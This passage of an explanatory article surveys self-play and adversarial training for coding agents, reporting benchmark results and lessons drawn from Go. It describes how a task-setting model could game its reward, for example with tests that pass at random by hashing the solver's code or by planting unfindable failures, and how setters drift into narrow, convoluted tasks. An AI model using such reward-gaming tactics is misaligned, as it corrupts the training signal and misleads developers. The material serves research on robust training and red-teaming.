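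In one case, the coder's solution to a problem about finding three numbers with a given sum passed all the human-written tests but mishandled duplicates. The tester learned to expose this with lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1. On average, though, the benefit was small. The smallest coder scored 57.0% on three benchmarks after training against the tester, compared with 56.2% after training on human-written tests and 55.9% after self-play with a single model. The largest coder scored between 70.4% and 70.7% with all three methods.

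### Why this is not chess

The rewards in Self-play SWE-RL look almost zero-sum. If some attempts at a bug succeed, and s is the fraction that do, the solver averages 2s − 1 and the setter earns 1 − 1.8s, which add up to only 0.2s. But the setter can make the solver fail without exposing any mistake that the solver could learn from, whereas a move that beats an opponent in chess exposes a real mistake.

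In an appendix, Wei and colleagues show that the setter has one best solve rate to aim for. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the setter's average reward over eight attempts works out as

1 − 1.8 × (p + (1 − p)⁸)

The setter's average reward is highest, at 0.37, when each attempt at a bug has about a 26% chance of succeeding. If the setter makes bugs so hard that the chance is 5%, all eight attempts fail two times in three, and its average reward drops to −0.28.

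A setter with enough freedom has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best against every possible opponent: it can hold the solver at the best rate whatever the solver does. The appendix's example is a test that passes at random with probability p, regardless of the code. Requiring tests to give the same result every time doesn't prevent this, because the test can compute its "random" number from the text of the solver's code. If the original code must always pass, the test can check for that code and pass it.

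Self-play SWE-RL restores the original test files, but the setter still writes the script that runs them and the program that reads the results, so in principle it could put the coin toss there. Even if all the testing code were fixed, the setter could plant a random failure in the project and scramble the rest of the code until the solver could not find it. The solver would then do best to change nothing. According to a footnote, this version is "not technically a dominant strategy", since the solver could make the code worse, though it has no reason to.

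A setter with less freedom could get stuck on a single kind of difficulty. It might set multiplications of longer and longer numbers, or chain several tasks together and require the solver to complete them all. If the solver completes each task 80% of the time, it completes a chain of six 26% of the time. Once it completes each task 90% of the time, the setter can bring the success rate back to 25% by lengthening the chain to 13. The setter keeps earning its reward while the solver practises the same narrow skill, even though every verdict is correct.

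The proposed mitigations limit how far self-play goes. The setter should base its tasks on large and varied collections of real code, stay close to its original instructions, and stop training before it settles on such strategies. The researchers also advise against using self-play to improve natural language without continued contact with human language, because two agents can develop their own language that works well between them. These limits are sensible, but they give up much of the appeal of self-play, which in Go and chess came from continuing for millions of games. According to the appendix, a setter unaware of its training setup might never find the optimal strategies, however intelligent it was.

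Longer runs suggest that a less deliberate version of the problem does occur. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), one model invented theorems for another to prove in Lean. When the setter's reward depended only on the solve rate, its theorems became long and convoluted, and more than 80% ended in a choice between alternatives, such as "A or B". The theorems stopped helping the solver learn to solve its 3,323 target problems.

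The remedy was a third model, the guide, which scored how relevant and clear each theorem was. The theorems then stayed simple, and after 200 rounds the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model could in four attempts at each. The guide is itself an imperfect verifier, and the researchers had to refine its instructions by reading the theorems for flaws. Freezing the setter was not a good alternative, because the solver soon learned all it could from the setter's theorems.

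Self-play for bug fixing can drift in a similar way. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model to both plant and fix bugs in short Python programs. The model improved at first, then got worse at fixing realistic bugs, especially those that people had made or edited. The tests could confirm that a bug broke the program, but not that anyone would write it.

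### Whether setter and solver share blind spots

Self-play SWE-RL has a more basic problem as a way to find blind spots. An adversary in Go gets the most reward when it wins every game, but this setter loses 0.8 points if the solver fails every attempt. The penalty discourages impossible tasks, but it equally discourages bugs that expose a complete blind spot. The setter also shares the solver's weights, so it may not generate such bugs at all.

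Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how a model's mistakes carry over into its tests. They collected faulty programs from five models and asked each model to write tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone detected 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not close the gap.

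The tests that models wrote after seeing the code often ran the faulty part of the program but expected the wrong answer. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) likewise concludes that people still need to check the expected answers in model-written tests.

In Code-A1, however, seeing the code helped the tester. When the tester couldn't see it, the smallest coder's average fell from 57.0% to 55.0%. The two results are compatible because Code-A1 takes the correct outputs from a known solution. Reading the code seems to help a tester choose inputs that expose bugs but makes it worse at predicting the correct output. *ACE* (2026) separates these tasks by having its adversary write only inputs.

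Few programming problems outside a benchmark come with a known solution. One substitute is to generate many programs and tests and trust those that agree, but they can agree because they share a mistake. *CoSPlay* (2026) points out that a test every candidate program fails may be valid and expose a bug they all share, so discarding it could mean losing the most useful test.

Giving the roles separate weights may not be enough. When Choi and colleagues did this, the average fix rate after ordinary self-play was 19.6%, compared with 20.9% with shared weights. Both rates are well below the 29.1% in their main results, so only the comparison between the two is informative. They attribute the drift to the reward. The separate models also started as copies of each other, so they could still have shared blind spots.

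A different model can sometimes solve tasks on which the first fails. Liang and colleagues gave another model four attempts at each of the 47 tasks their own model had always failed, and it solved 17 at least once. But the second model was stronger overall, and the first might have solved some of the tasks with four more attempts, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the difference between them. The study of faulty code leaves a similar question open, because no model wrote tests for another model's programs.

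### Lessons from Go for coding agents

The Go experiments suggest several ways to find and repair weaknesses in coding agents, though researchers have tried only some of them on code.

The most direct way to look for remaining gaps is to freeze the agent and train a separate adversary to make it fail, which is how researchers found the ring attack. The adversary's reward should keep rising with the agent's failure rate, all the way to 100%. Its tasks must also be fair, or it could win by scrambling the code, so each task should come with a working fix that a person or another agent found without seeing the answer.

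None of the coding systems above trains an adversary in this way. Choi and colleagues did something close when they tested bugs from successive versions of their setter on a frozen fixer, which repaired fewer and fewer of them. But the setter had trained alongside the fixer and was rewarded for bugs of medium difficulty. A dedicated adversary might find more weaknesses, although failing to find any would still be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

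Developers should reserve some of the failures the adversary finds for a final test. Once an agent has trained on an attack, its resistance to that attack is little evidence of how it will handle the next one. Code-A1 instead feeds failed tests straight back into training through its Mistake Book. This helps the coder, whose average fell to 55.8% without it, but leaves no unseen failures for testing. Choi and colleagues did hold back 127 tasks with bugs from four sources, which is how they noticed the drift. Holding failures back leaves known faults unrepaired for longer, and the held-out set stops being independent once developers use its results to make decisions.

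A pass rate is more informative when reported with the compute used to find an exploit. An agent that passes 95% of ordinary tasks may be safer than one that passes 97%, if training an adversary to reliably defeat the first takes a tenth of that agent's training compute and defeating the second takes only a thousandth. None of these studies of coding agents reports the compute used to find an exploit. That figure would only be an upper limit on the compute an attack needs, because a better method may need less, and anyone can copy a published exploit with almost none.

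After each repair, a fresh adversary should attack the agent again, as new adversaries did with the repaired Go engines. Code-A1's tester keeps training as the coder improves, and over time the number of new failures came close to the number of repaired ones. Code-A1 describes this as a balance between two improving models, but it could also happen because the tester gets stuck on familiar kinds of bug. Training new testers from different starting points could distinguish the two explanations, though each tester would need its own training run.

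Adding rare cases to training, as KataGo's developers did with rings, has the best support so far. Choi and colleagues mixed realistic bugs into the fixer's training and rewarded the setter for making similar ones, which raised the average fix rate from 29.1% to 36.1%. As few as 50 examples helped. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the setter for tasks that would change the solver in the same direction as a reference set of problems would. This reward beat Absolute Zero's on all eight benchmarks, by 1.5 points on coding.

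Seeding mostly helps with the cases developers thought to include. With only human-made examples, the fixer repaired 67.5% of human-made bugs but no more than 12% of those from two language models. With mixed examples, it repaired 65.0% of the human-made bugs and 21.3% of those from each model.

Testers that differ from the agent should also help, because a copy of the agent is likely to miss the same faults. Liang and colleagues used a second model to demonstrate solutions and select tasks, and reached 31.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 29.1% for self-play alone. Adding only the second model's demonstrations to self-play gave 29.9%, so the choice of tasks seems to matter too. An easier first step is to have the tester write its expected answers before it sees the code. But models that differ in design can still share a weakness, as Go engines did with rings of stones, so developers should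 measure whether two testers miss the same faults before treating them as independent.
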